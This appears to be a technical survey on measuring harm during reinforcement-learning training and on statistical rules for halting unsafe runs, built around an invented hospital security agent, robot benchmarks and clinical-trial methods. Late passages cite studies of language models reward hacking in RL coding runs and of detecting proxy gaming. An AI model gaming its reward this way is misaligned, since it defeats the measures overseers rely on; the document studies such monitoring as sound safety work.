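Ray and his co-authors recommended the cost rate in 2019 as a measure of safety over the whole of training. They included costs below the limit because, they argued, equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Multiplying the cost rate by the episode length gives the average cost per episode, which is 10 here and just meets the limit. They acknowledged that the cost rate hides swings in cost and that a long run can dilute early harm. If the hospital agent trained for ten more episodes at a cost of 3 each, its cost rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.065, while the number of steps with a nurse locked out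 would rise from 100 to 130.

In their own experiments, a Lagrangian algorithm ended training with 2.6% as much excess cost as an algorithm that ignored cost, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of the other algorithm's. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because the cost rate includes cost that the limit allows. Even so, comparing only the final policies would have made the training look much safer than it was.

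Violation regret adds up the gaps between each policy's cost and the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguished a weaker version, in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones, from a stronger version that counts only the amounts over the limit. The hospital run scores zero on the weaker version because the 34 steps over the limit in episodes 1, 2, 4 and 6 equal the 34 under it in the other six. Müller and colleagues note that an algorithm can score zero this way while being unsafe in every second episode, and object that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

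The weaker version is still in use. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, adds up the gaps before it discards negative values. One reason may be that the stronger version is harder to guarantee. The bound that Müller and colleagues proved for it grows as $T^{0.93}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound by about 1.9. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), Zuo, Wang and He proved a bound that hardly grows with $T$, though the bound itself could still be large. Their algorithm trains against a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it gradually, no faster than its errors shrink. They support the stronger version with the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm.

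Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, go further and guarantee, with high probability, that no policy exceeds the limit at any point in training. Their main algorithms need a starting policy known to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based driving program, and its expected costs. Even this guarantee covers only costs above the limit. In the hospital run, 66 of the 100 steps with a nurse locked out fell within the limit, and a run with zero violation could also include 66 such steps.

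The share of unsafe policies does not measure how far each one exceeds the limit, so a policy with a cost of 11 counts the same as one with a cost of 30. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) reports the complement, the share of safe policies, for simulated robots that must avoid obstacles. It ranged from 2.17% for a Lagrangian algorithm whose multiplier started at zero to 99.96% for the paper's own method. What "safe" means here depends heavily on the limit. Without discounting, the cost function guarantees that a safe policy completes an episode without a collision with probability at least $1-\beta T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ is a setting that the designer chooses. For the simpler robot, $\beta$ was 0.01 and $T$ was 50, so the guarantee was only 50%. For the other robot, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the bound was negative, so it guaranteed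 nothing. The robots may have collided far less often than these bounds allow, but the share of safe policies does not show whether they did.

### Overshoot during training in CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a more recent set of simulated robot tasks, reports harm during training alongside the final results. The agents trained on eight tasks, each with a limit of 25 per episode.

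| Task | What the robot has to do | What adds to the cost | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move to a series of targets | Touching an obstacle or entering a hazard zone | 1,000 |
| Push | Push a block to a target | Touching an obstacle or entering a hazard zone | 2,000 |
| Circle | Circle a fixed point | Leaving the permitted area | 1,000 |
| Velocity | Run forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 2,000 |
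| Height | Move forward under a low ceiling | Rising above a set height, by how far | 1,000 |
| Lift | Walk on some of its feet | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | 500 |
| Pathway | Walk along a path with hazard zones | Stepping in a zone, by how deep, and falling over | 2,000 |
| Reach | Move a jointed arm to a target | Passing the arm over a hazard | 200 |

Their measure of cumulative violation is the one in the hospital example, written as an integral over training:

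$$\mathrm{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\bigr)\,dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5 per episode.

The comparison covered four algorithms on the easiest version of each task, with results averaged over ten runs. Two were Lagrangian, and one of these had a controller to damp swings in the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on violations. A third, P3O, increases a penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The fourth, FOCOPS, restricts how far each update can move the policy. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian algorithms on five of the eight tasks, judged by the area under the reward curve. It also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where any violation occurred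 (all except Circle). None of the four algorithms exceeded the limit on the other two tasks, Height and Pathway.

On Velocity, P3O exceeded the cost limit by an average of more than 25 per episode over training. Its final policy had a cost of 19.3, well within the limit, so a table of final costs would not show these violations. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit on Velocity, but it barely learned to run, with a final reward of 228 compared with P3O's 1,626. An agent that hardly does anything will score well on any of these metrics, so researchers report reward alongside them.

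Cumulative violation can also miss or understate harm. Tomilin and colleagues logged costs once every million steps, so a short spike could fall between two records or disappear into an average. Dividing by the length of training dilutes early harm, as it does in the cost rate.

### Harm compared with a baseline

A fixed limit doesn't account for what would have happened without the agent. If an attacker is about to cut off the hospital's records no matter what anyone does, the outage counts toward the agent's limit even though the agent didn't cause it. Another agent might stay within the limit while locking out nurses who would have kept their access under a simpler program. Counterfactual harm compares each outcome with what a baseline action or policy would have produced in the same circumstances.

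Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with four imaginary patients who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Giving everyone surgery at both stages produces the highest total outcome, 30, but half the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Replacing surgery with medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate, from 1/2 to 1/4. For patients in state $x$, the harm rate of action $a$ compared with baseline $a'$ is

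$$P\bigl(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x\bigr),$$

where $Y(a)$ is the patient's outcome under action $a$. A second measure, the harm value, is the average size of the loss, counting patients who did not lose as zero.

No one can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Researchers can estimate the average outcome of each treatment from data on enough comparable patients, provided that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. But the harm rate also depends on the correlation, $\rho$, between a patient's two outcomes, which no amount of such data can determine. Suppose surgery improves the average outcome by 1 point, and outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. By the paper's formula, surgery harms 36% of patients if $\rho$ is 0 and 13% if $\rho$ is 0.9. The paper recommends repeating the calculation for a range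 of plausible correlations.

The problem is smaller when harm is a rare yes-or-no event. If a new agent does harm in 3% of episodes and the baseline does harm in 1%, the new agent does harm that the baseline would have avoided in between 2% and 3% of episodes, however the two outcomes are correlated. The hospital team could estimate the two agents' harm rates by letting the baseline program handle a random tenth of the attacks, as the equivalent of a trial's control arm. The comparison would stay fair if attacks became more severe, because both systems would face the same mix. The drawbacks are that a tenth of the episodes would provide no data on the new agent, and that comparing two uncertain rates takes more data than testing one rate against a fixed limit.

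A simulator can isolate the harm an agent causes, because it can replay an episode with a different policy and the same random events. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) use this to train a simulated rover and a tractor-trailer. At each state the agent visits, they work out what chance events occurred, rerun the situation under a default safe policy, and count only the violation beyond what the default would have caused. For instance, if a crash is already unavoidable and the default is to brake, the agent is to blame only for hitting harder than it would have if it had braked. The comparison has to be made event by event, because an average can hide harm. Suppose the rover skids off the track on ten icy corners that the default would have handled, but handles ten others where the default would have skidded. The two are equally safe on average, but the rover has still caused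 ten accidents.

A team can run a simple sequential test on replayed episodes. The team ignores every episode in which both policies do harm or neither does. If the new agent is no worse than the default, it should be the harmful one in at most half of the rest. With an alternative of three-quarters, each episode in which only the agent does harm multiplies the likelihood ratio from the previous section by 1.5, and each in which only the default does harm halves it. Eight in a row in which only the agent does harm would be enough to halt it at an alpha of 5%. The method depends on a faithful simulator. It also depends on a safe default policy, because a harmful agent can look safe when compared with a harmful default.

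### Which metrics can feed a stopping rule

A stopping rule needs a value for each episode as it finishes, a denominator, a severity scale, and a tolerated level that someone can justify. Safe-exploration metrics differ most on the per-episode value.

Violation regret with cancellation is a misleading record of harm because episodes below the cost limit offset those above it. The clinical boundaries use a very close statistic. In the group sequential tests, $S_k$ was the number of harmful episodes minus the number expected at the tolerated rate. Replacing the count with total cost, and the expected number with $d$ per episode, gives the regret with cancellation, except that the result uses observed costs where the regret uses expected ones. These tests therefore share the same weakness, which a CUSUM chart reduces by resetting to zero whenever its sum would turn negative. The Lagrange multiplier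 also never falls below zero, so it already works as a crude CUSUM of excess cost, though without a known false-alarm rate.

Regret without cancellation looks like the better candidate, but it is harder to use because it is defined by each policy's expected cost, and the log contains only observed costs. For example, a policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 10, so its true regret is zero if the limit is 10. Computing the excess from single episodes gives 90 in one episode out of ten, an average of 9 per episode, which makes a policy within its limit look badly unsafe. Averaging costs over 100 episodes before computing the excess reduces the error to about 1.2 per episode, but a policy in training may not last that long. The same problem affects cumulative violation and the share of unsafe policies.

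| Metric | Value for each episode | Denominator | Severity | Tolerated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final episode cost | None until training ends | One policy | Through the cost | $d$ |
| Cost rate | Observed cost | Steps | Through the cost | $d$ divided by steps per episode |
| Regret with cancellation | Observed cost minus $d$ | Episodes so far | Through the cost | Zero |
| Regret without cancellation, cumulative violation | Needs many episodes per policy | Episodes or steps | Through the cost | Zero, or a chosen excess |
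| Share of unsafe policies | Needs many episodes per policy | Policies | None | A chosen share |
| Counterfactual harm | Needs a replay; random controls give only averages | Episodes | Size of the loss | Zero, or a chosen excess |

A test based on an e-process can use observed costs directly. An episode with cost $X$ multiplies the evidence by $1 + s(X-d)$, where the stake $s$ is between 0 and $1/d$. The usual threshold of 20 keeps alpha at or below 5% as long as the expected cost of each episode, given the past, is at most $d$. With $s = 0.02$, and treating the listed costs as observed, the evidence in the hospital run rises to 1.62 after two episodes, then falls to 0.88 by the tenth. Ten episodes are far too few to reach 20 at this stake unless the costs are much higher.

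This test requires only that costs never be negative, but a developer who wants to conclude that the agent is safe also needs an upper bound on them. If one episode in 10,000 has a cost of 100,000 and the rest have none, the expected cost is 10, but there is a 90% chance that the first 1,000 episodes will all have zero cost. The hospital cost avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 100 per episode.

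The tolerated level is a weak point of all the robot benchmarks. CRAX uses a limit of 25 whether an episode lasts 200 steps or 2,000, so the limit is ten times as strict per step in the longest tasks as in the shortest. On Height and Pathway, even an algorithm that ignored cost ended training within the limit. The speed limit in Velocity is based on the speed an unconstrained robot reaches, so it is unrelated to injury. These flaws don't matter much for ranking algorithms, which is the benchmark's purpose, but a developer could not justify halting or continuing a real system based on such a limit.

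*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) addresses cases where the right limit is unknown in advance, such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Its algorithm estimates the limit from experience, and one version uses a deliberately strict estimate until it has more data. This helps when a limit already exists and the environment reveals it. But people have to decide how many lockouts a hospital should tolerate, and they can justify their limit by using the system being replaced as a baseline and requiring the new agent to do no more harm.

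### Minor and grave harms in one cost

By default, Safety Gym records a cost of 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe. The simulator can report each kind of hazard separately, but Ray and his co-authors combined them into a single constraint for their experiments. Under that constraint, knocking over a vase and hitting a moving object count the same, and doing both at once still records a cost of 1.

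Even when events are weighted by severity, a metric can improve while patients face more danger. Suppose the hospital team assigns a weight of 1 to each time a nurse has to log in again and 50 to each time a bedside monitor loses its connection. An early policy causes 20 extra logins per episode and never disconnects a monitor, so its weighted total averages 20. A later policy causes only five extra logins but disconnects a monitor in one episode out of ten, for an average of $5 + 0.1 \times 50 = 10$. The total has halved, and every metric based on it has improved, even though the later policy frequently puts patients in danger and the early one never did.

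The later policy would have the higher weighted total only if a disconnection had a weight above 150. If disconnections happened in one episode out of 1,000, the weight would have to exceed 15,000. With weights that large, the total depends almost entirely on whether a disconnection has happened yet, so no single weight can both rank the later policy as worse and show a gradual rise in lockouts.

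A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, so they don't have to be added up. The hospital team could have a separate rule for each kind of harm, as the investigators in the bone marrow trial did. It could use an e-process or a scheduled boundary for extra logins and halt the agent at the first disconnected monitor. Halting at the first event requires no weight or estimated rate. For harms in between, the team could give each its own tolerated level and a share of alpha, with larger shares for more serious harms because a missed alarm about those does more damage. Weights are still useful among harms of similar severity, if the team sets them before the run. Otherwise, people under pressure to keep training could choose weights that make the harms that have already occurred look minor.

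## Halting a system whose harm rate changes as it learns

Every patient in a drug trial adds evidence about the same treatment, but an RL policy changes with training, and after 5,000 episodes it may be very different from the policy at the start. Early on, a normal system makes mistakes that it will later stop making, and a stopping rule that doesn't account for this would halt almost every run. But a rule that allows for learning may also fail to halt a system that is learning badly.

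### The trial assumptions in a training run

Stopping boundaries in clinical trials assume that the treatment stays the same, that subjects are independent of one another, that the total amount of information is planned in advance, and that interim results do not affect when the data are analyzed. Training can violate all four assumptions, each with different consequences.

The cap on false alarms still holds when the policy changes, as long as the chance of harm in each episode, given everything before it, never exceeds the tolerated 1%. This condition is enough for both the hospital agent's e-process and scheduled boundaries on counts. For count boundaries, the reason is that each episode can be paired with a coin that lands on "harm" exactly 1% of the time, and always does so when the episode is harmful. The agent's count of harms can then never exceed the coins' count, so the agent is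 no more likely to cross any boundary than a system with a constant 1% harm rate.

If a run starts at a 5% harm rate and improves, the null hypothesis is false from the first episode. An alarm is then correct about the current harm rate, but developers learn little from it about whether training is going well. The fix is to test a null hypothesis that a healthy run satisfies. If the rate instead starts low and rises late, the cap on false alarms still holds but the test loses power, a problem that CUSUM charts address.

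Shared policies are a more serious problem. Many RL systems collect a batch of rollouts, which are episodes run in parallel under one policy, before each update. Suppose each batch has 100 rollouts, and one policy in five causes harm in 5% of episodes while the others cause none. The average harm rate is 1%, but the harms cluster, so the variance of the count is five times what it would be if episodes were independent. A single test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 23% of the time.

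The team can fix this by treating each batch as one observation. If a share $X$ of the batch's rollouts is harmful, the team multiplies the evidence by $1 + s(X - 0.01)$, with the stake $s$ fixed before the batch starts. The test is valid if the expected share, given the earlier batches, is at most 1%. Updating the evidence after every rollout would not be valid, because harms early in a batch make it more likely that the current policy is a bad one and that more harms will follow. A developer who wants every individual policy to stay below 1% can still treat each rollout as an observation, since a policy that causes harm in 5% of rollouts would exceed that limit and should trigger an alarm.

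Parallel rollouts also delay the halt. If 1,000 rollouts are running when the rule triggers, a system with a 5% harm rate will do harm in about 50 of them unless the team can interrupt them. A team with a harm budget can prevent an overshoot by never running more rollouts at once than the harms left in the budget, if each rollout can cause at most one harm.

When the amount of training differs from the plan, the main effect is a loss of statistical power. If training ends early because the system has learned enough, some alpha goes unspent. If training runs long, giving a scheduled rule another 5% of alpha would raise the overall chance of a false alarm, whereas an e-process can continue.

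Even when a run has a planned length, the share of episodes completed can be a poor measure of information. When harm is concentrated at the start, so is the information about it. In the example below, the first tenth of the episodes contains about 35% of the expected harms. At that point, an O'Brien-Fleming-type rule would require a $Z$ of about 6.1 if information is measured by episodes, but only about 3.1 if it is measured by expected harms.

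Harmful episodes change the policy by design, and engineers may respond to a rising count of them by adjusting the learning rate or replacing an environment. An e-process allows both, as long as the team sets the tolerated rate and the stake for each episode before seeing its outcome. Raising the tolerated rate after a bad week would invalidate the guarantee. Scheduled tests that compare two treatments are more fragile, because their stopping boundaries depend on correlations between looks, which adaptive choices can change.

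### A healthy run that starts at 5%

The figures in this example are calculations for the invented hospital agent. Suppose a healthy run lasts 10,000 episodes, and its harm rate in episode $n$ is

$$q_n = 0.5\% + 4.5\% \times e^{-n/1000}.$$

The harm rate starts at 5%, falls to about 2.2% by episode 1,000, and levels off at 0.5%. The run causes about 95 harms in total, an average rate of just under 1%.

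The earlier e-process with a constant limit of 1% and an alternative of 3% would almost certainly halt this run. It stops at the fourth harmful episode if that comes by episode 72, which happens nearly half the time when the starting rate is 5%. By episode 100 it has halted more than half of all healthy runs.

One fix is to set the tolerated rate at each stage to the harm rate developers expect from a healthy run, called the reference learning curve. Here the curve is $q_n$ itself, and the alternative is $2q_n$. A harmful episode then doubles the evidence, and a harmless one multiplies it by $(1-2q_n)/(1-q_n)$, which is about 0.947 at the start and 0.995 near the end. The usual threshold of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% if the chance of harm never exceeds the curve.

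Another option is to limit the running average of the harm rate. A limit of 1% fails because the healthy run's average is 3.3% after 1,000 episodes and does not fall below 1% until about episode 9,000. The limit therefore needs an allowance for early learning. The healthy run's expected number of harms exceeds 1% of the episodes so far by at most 29, at about episode 2,200. The null hypothesis can then be that the probabilities of harm in the first $n$ episodes add up to no more than $29 + 0.01n$.

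If $H_n$ is the number of harmful episodes so far, a suitable e-process is

$$E_n = \exp\left[\lambda H_n - (e^\lambda - 1)(29 + 0.01n)\right].$$

An episode whose probability of harm is $\pi$ multiplies $e^{\lambda H_n}$ by $1 + \pi(e^\lambda - 1)$ on average, which is at most $e^{\pi(e^\lambda-1)}$. The subtracted term is large enough to cancel this growth whenever the null hypothesis is true. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the rule halts the run when the count $H_n$ reaches about 43 plus 1.23 for every 100 episodes.

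The simplest fix is a harm budget of 150. It requires no assumptions about how harm is spread over the run or whether episodes are independent, but both affect its chance of stopping a healthy run.

The table compares the rules on the healthy run and three others. The third run starts at 5% but settles at 1% instead of 0.5%. The fourth reaches the healthy level but takes twice as long. Percentages and episode numbers are approximate and assume that episodes are independent given their harm rates.

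| Run | Harms if never halted | Constant 1% limit | Reference curve | Running average with allowance | Budget of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 95 | Halts early | Halts at most 5% | Halts at most 5% | Almost never halts |
| Stuck at 5% | 500 | Halts near episode 100 | Halts near 1,000 | Halts near 1,150 | Halts near 3,000 |
| Settles at 1% | 140 | Halts early | Halts about half | Usually passes | Halts about 20% |
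| Learns half as fast | 139 | Halts early | Usually halts | Usually halts | Halts about 20% |

The reference curve limits the run stuck at 5% to about 50 harms, compared with 150 under the budget. Stopping the run takes 1,000 episodes because it looks the same as a healthy run at first, and no rule can distinguish the two until the healthy run would have improved.

The budget treats the last two runs alike because each causes about 140 harms. But over another 10,000 episodes, the run that settled at 1% would cause about 100 more harms, and the slow learner only about 50. A budget limits harm during training but is a poor test of whether a system has become safe.

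The reference-curve test also performs poorly on the run that settles at 1%. The run's harm rate is at first only slightly above the curve, well short of the alternative, which is twice the curve. The evidence for the alternative therefore tends to fall until about episode 2,200, and the test must later make up that loss before it can halt the run. The team could split alpha between this test and a second one that starts at episode 3,000. The second test would halt more than 90% of such runs, typically around episode 5,500.

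The same weakness appears when the harm rate rises late in a run. Suppose a healthy run jumps to a 3% harm rate at episode 8,000. It ends with about 145 harms, so the budget and the running average will probably both miss the change. A CUSUM chart that follows the reference curve would detect the jump after about 770 episodes, 23 of them harmful, if its threshold is set at 200,000 to cap the chance of a false alarm at 5%. A reasonable design would therefore use the chart to detect unexpected harm and keep the budget in case the chart fails.

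A harm budget can also guide a run before the budget is used up. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cost limit for each action from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context, and modifies actions that would exceed it. Dividing the remaining budget evenly over the remaining episodes would be too strict for the healthy run. After 1,000 episodes, that run has about 117 harms left for the other 9,000, which allows a rate of 1.3% per episode, but its current rate is still 2.2%.

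Some papers use "safety budget" for a setting that controls how cautious the agent is, not for a cap on harm. In one of the simulated tasks in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), a budget of 0.1 led to an average of 124 crashes during training, and a budget of 0.001 led to 0.3. A developer would have to run experiments to find out how many crashes each value allows.

### Errors in the reference curve

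The obvious way to get a reference curve is to average earlier healthy runs, but the curve's relative error is then largest where the tolerated rate is lowest. If the hospital team averaged five such runs, they would together contain about 167 harms in the first 1,000 episodes, giving a standard error of about 8% for the early rate. In the last 1,000 episodes they would contain only about 25 harms, and the standard error would be 20%.

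Averaging also hides differences between healthy runs. Between episodes 2,000 and 4,000, the slow learner in the table has about twice the reference rate, which is what the test was designed to detect. The false-alarm guarantee covers only runs at or below the curve, so it doesn't apply to this one. If the developers consider slow learning acceptable, they need a curve near the top of the range for healthy runs, which will delay the detection of harmful runs.

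Evidence from language models suggests that this variation can be large. *SimHack* (2026) records 325 RL runs on coding tasks and studies when reward hacking becomes detectable. The onset depended on the training recipe and on chance, as well as on the model's initial tendency to hack. For example, presenting easy tasks before hard ones made hacking worse, and using more rollouts per task brought it on sooner. The paper's simulator predicted the distribution of onset times more accurately than five real runs of the same recipe did. This suggests that small reference samples can be unreliable and that simulation could supplement them.

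A curve from one algorithm also may not suit another, because the algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues compared exceeded the cost limit by very different amounts during training.

Harm may not decline smoothly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which a shortcut was absent or weak at first, then quickly became much more common. In the simulations in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations came in bursts when the agent met unfamiliar conditions. A falling curve is useful for detecting a rise in reward hacking because it tolerates little harm late in the run. It is less suitable for bursts that a healthy system will learn to handle, because it may raise an alarm whenever conditions change.

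A developer with no earlier runs might take the baseline from the start of the current one. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does this for one of its detectors, which learns an expected correlation from the initial phase of training. This method would be dangerous for harm rates. The hospital agent's average over its first 1,000 episodes is 3.3%, so a system that stayed at 3% for the rest of training would look normal.

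The same paper sets an alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores from training data. If new data resemble the training data, about one observation in ten will exceed the threshold even when nothing is wrong. That rate may be fine for choosing episodes to review, but a rule that halted training at the first alarm would stop nearly every run.

A reference curve also shows how much harm usually occurs, which may be more than is acceptable. If five earlier agents each locked nurses out in 5% of early episodes, that rate is normal for the training method, but the hospital need not tolerate it. The team should first decide how much harm is acceptable. If the reference curve exceeds that level, the team should run early training in a simulator.

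### Discarding unsafe actions

Another option is to test individual actions, which avoids much of the trouble with a changing policy. Blocking a certain address, for example, is a stable treatment if its chance of locking out a nurse stays the same while the agent learns how often to block it.

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies this idea in a multi-armed bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown properties. Each machine has a fixed probability of giving a safe result, and its results are independent. If only flawless machines are acceptable, the learner discards each one at its first unsafe result. Otherwise it runs a separate SPRT on each machine and discards the machine when the likelihood ratio reaches $1/\alpha$. The learner never accepts a machine as safe, so it keeps monitoring each machine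 for as long as the machine is in use.

The designers choose a safety requirement $\mu$ and a margin $\varepsilon$. The procedure eventually discards every machine whose probability of a safe result is $\mu$ or lower, and on average it keeps at least a share $1-\alpha$ of those at $\mu+\varepsilon$ or higher. The expected number of tries before it discards an unsafe machine is at most

$$1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu+\varepsilon} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu-\varepsilon}.$$

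With a requirement of 90%, a margin of five percentage points and an alpha of 5%, the bound for a machine that is safe exactly 90% of the time is about 146 tries. Narrowing the margin to two points raises that bound to nearly 1,200. With the narrower margin, a machine that is safe only 80% of the time would be discarded after roughly 110 tries, because it fails more often.

Simulations with 1,000 machines, whose probabilities of a safe result ranged from 80% to 100%, agreed with the theory. The procedure eventually discarded every unsafe machine, after which the number of tries on unsafe machines stopped growing. With a higher alpha or a wider margin, it found the unsafe machines sooner but also discarded more safe ones.

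*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the learner must keep trying every remaining machine with at least a certain probability, or it may take too long to find the unsafe ones. An ordinary RL agent often stops trying actions that earn little reward, so it may leave some untested and return to one much later.

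The 2021 paper also extends the approach to Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to harm several steps later. In the strictest version, where no harm is acceptable, the algorithm learns which combinations of state and action lead to unsafe events and excludes them. Some unsafe events during training are unavoidable because the learner starts with no model of its surroundings, and it is exposed to more of them when an action's consequences take longer to appear. The approach would be hard to apply directly to a large language model, which rarely encounters exactly the same state twice. It seems better suited to the hospital agent, which has a limited set of commands, although the harm from a command may still depend on the attack.

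A known safe option can reduce the need to try harmful actions. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start with a baseline action and mix it with unfamiliar ones, keeping the expected reward above a fixed threshold at every stage with high probability. They contrast this with "conservative" bandits, which limit the cumulative loss and can therefore do much worse than the baseline at one stage after doing well in earlier ones. Their main motivation is clinical trials, where a patient gains nothing from the good results of earlier patients. The method assumes that the baseline is safe and that reward depends linearly on the action, with fixed coefficients.

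### Safety budgets in A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company assigns users or time periods to different versions of a product, either at random or in turn. *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget* (Si, Blanchet and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that wants to find the best of several new designs without losing too much on bad ones. The experiment ends after $T$ trials, or sooner if the total reward falls $C$ below what the existing design would have earned. The company then adopts the new design with the highest average reward so far.

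The analysis assumes normally distributed rewards, a known average for the existing design and a fixed share of trials for each new one. As $T$ and $C$ grow in proportion, the chance of choosing the wrong design shrinks exponentially. This error can occur because the budget runs out before the comparison is clear or because the full experiment gives a misleading result. The more likely of these determines how fast the overall chance of error falls.

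A tight budget changes how the company should experiment. If all designs have equal variance, the ideal allocation gives the best design at least as many trials as it would get without a budget, because a good design uses less of the budget and keeps the experiment going. The company does not know in advance which design is best, so the result is more a guide to the ideal allocation than a ready-made procedure.

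This budget has the same defect as a model for halting RL that violation regret with cancellation has, because early gains offset later losses. A hospital agent could save staff 100 minutes and then deprive patients of 100 minutes of monitoring without using any of the budget.

### Alpha spending when actions have delayed effects

*Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to combining alpha spending with RL. It uses RL methods to analyse experiments on a single system, such as a city's ride-hailing network. Sending a driver across town affects the current passenger and where drivers are for the next hour, so periods under the old and new strategies cannot be treated as separate subjects.

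The test models the network as a Markov decision process. The state includes the numbers of requests and available drivers, the action is the dispatch strategy, and the outcome is drivers' income. The test compares the long-term value of always using the new strategy with that of always using the old one. A comparison of immediate outcomes can miss delayed effects entirely. In an artificial example where an action affected only later outcomes, an ordinary t-test detected the effect 4% of the time, compared with 73% for the new test.

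The standard boundary calculation relies on the correlation between two looks being $\sqrt{I_j/I_k}$. This can fail when the experimenters use early results to choose later actions. Different stages then have different mixtures of actions, which lead to different states, and the correlation depends on all of these. The paper keeps the spending function but replaces the usual integral with a bootstrap, a method that simulates many random versions of the test statistic from the data:

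1. At each look, estimate how the test statistic varies and how it is correlated with earlier looks.
2. Simulate 1,000 sequences of test statistics with those correlations and no treatment effect.
3. Remove the sequences that crossed an earlier boundary.
4. Set the new boundary so that the share of remaining sequences above it uses up the newly available alpha.

In simulations with five looks, the false-alarm rate was close to its target in most cases, including when the experimenters favoured the action that had done better so far. The paper also analyses a real two-week experiment in which a company alternated between two dispatch strategies every half hour. The first look came after a week, and the rest came daily. On day 12, the test found that the new strategy raised drivers' income by almost 2%. An ordinary t-test on the experiment gave a p-value of 0.18. As a check, the same test that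 found the increase was applied to an earlier experiment comparing the old strategy with itself, and it found no difference.

This method could help with the hospital agent if blocking an address today changes what attackers do tomorrow. But it compares two fixed policies and assumes that the way the system responds to an action doesn't change over time. Its guarantee also depends on a large sample, a good choice of state variables and interim analyses scheduled in advance. Because a training run produces a new policy after every update, the test would be better suited to comparing two saved copies of an agent than to monitoring the learner continuously.

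*Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) uses an O'Brien-Fleming spending function to decide when to move a trial from its randomized stage to a later stage that machine learning helps to run. Here too, alpha spending determines when to change an experiment, not when to halt a learning system.

### Testing models while they learn

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) appears to be the nearest direct application to RL training. It considers a language model that a hospital or law firm keeps training on its own data while using it. An automatic check marks each answer as a pass or a fail, for instance by looking for dosage errors. The aim is to keep failures below a set share, such as 5%, of the answers the system releases.

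The system gives each answer a confidence score and runs a separate e-process for each of 15 possible cut-offs. It then uses the most permissive cut-off with enough evidence of safety, and releases nothing if no cut-off qualifies. The null hypothesis is that a cut-off is unsafe, so the system withholds answers when it lacks data, whereas a halting rule starts from the hypothesis that the system is safe and would let it continue.

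Khosravi and Huo emphasize that every update can change both the confidence score and the model's failure rate. A test calibrated on one version may therefore be invalid for the next. Their e-processes use only scores and stakes fixed before each answer is checked, and the hospital agent's tests must meet the same condition.

The tests covered 480 simulated streams of questions from eight benchmarks, 160 streams with deliberate shifts in the data, and five experiments with models that continued to learn, over 10,300 rounds. Of the ten methods compared, only this one met the paper's safety criterion in every setting without withholding every answer. The bound on the failure rate includes terms that shrink as the system releases more answers, so it is weakest at the start. The bound also assumes that the model does not drift too quickly and that higher confidence goes with fewer failures.

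This method decides which answers to release, and training continues regardless. It would protect the hospital's staff from bad answers but would not stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. It also counts only the failures that the automatic check recognizes.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses e-processes to monitor a learned barrier certificate while a control system runs. The certificate is a mathematical function meant to show that the system will stay out of dangerous states, but because it is learned, it may be wrong. The monitor accumulates evidence of violations, so small but persistent violations eventually raise an alarm, while an isolated fluctuation has little lasting effect. Like the halting rules for the hospital agent, the monitor caps the chance of a false alarm, but those rules apply to a policy during training.

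### Many runs at once

A company may train hundreds of systems, each with its own halting rule. If each rule has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 100 healthy runs will produce an average of five false halts. If the runs are independent, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one. Related runs have the same average, but their false halts may cluster. For instance, a chance problem in a shared environment could halt dozens of runs in one week, followed by a year with no false halts.

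To cap the chance of even one false halt at 5%, the company could give each run an alpha of 0.05%. An e-process would then need to reach 2,000 instead of 20. For an agent with a 3% harm rate and a 1% limit, this raises the expected time to an alarm from about 230 episodes to 580, and the number of harms from 7 to 17. The correction interrupts fewer healthy runs but allows harmful runs to hurt more people. If a halt wastes only a few hours of computing, accepting five false halts is probably better.

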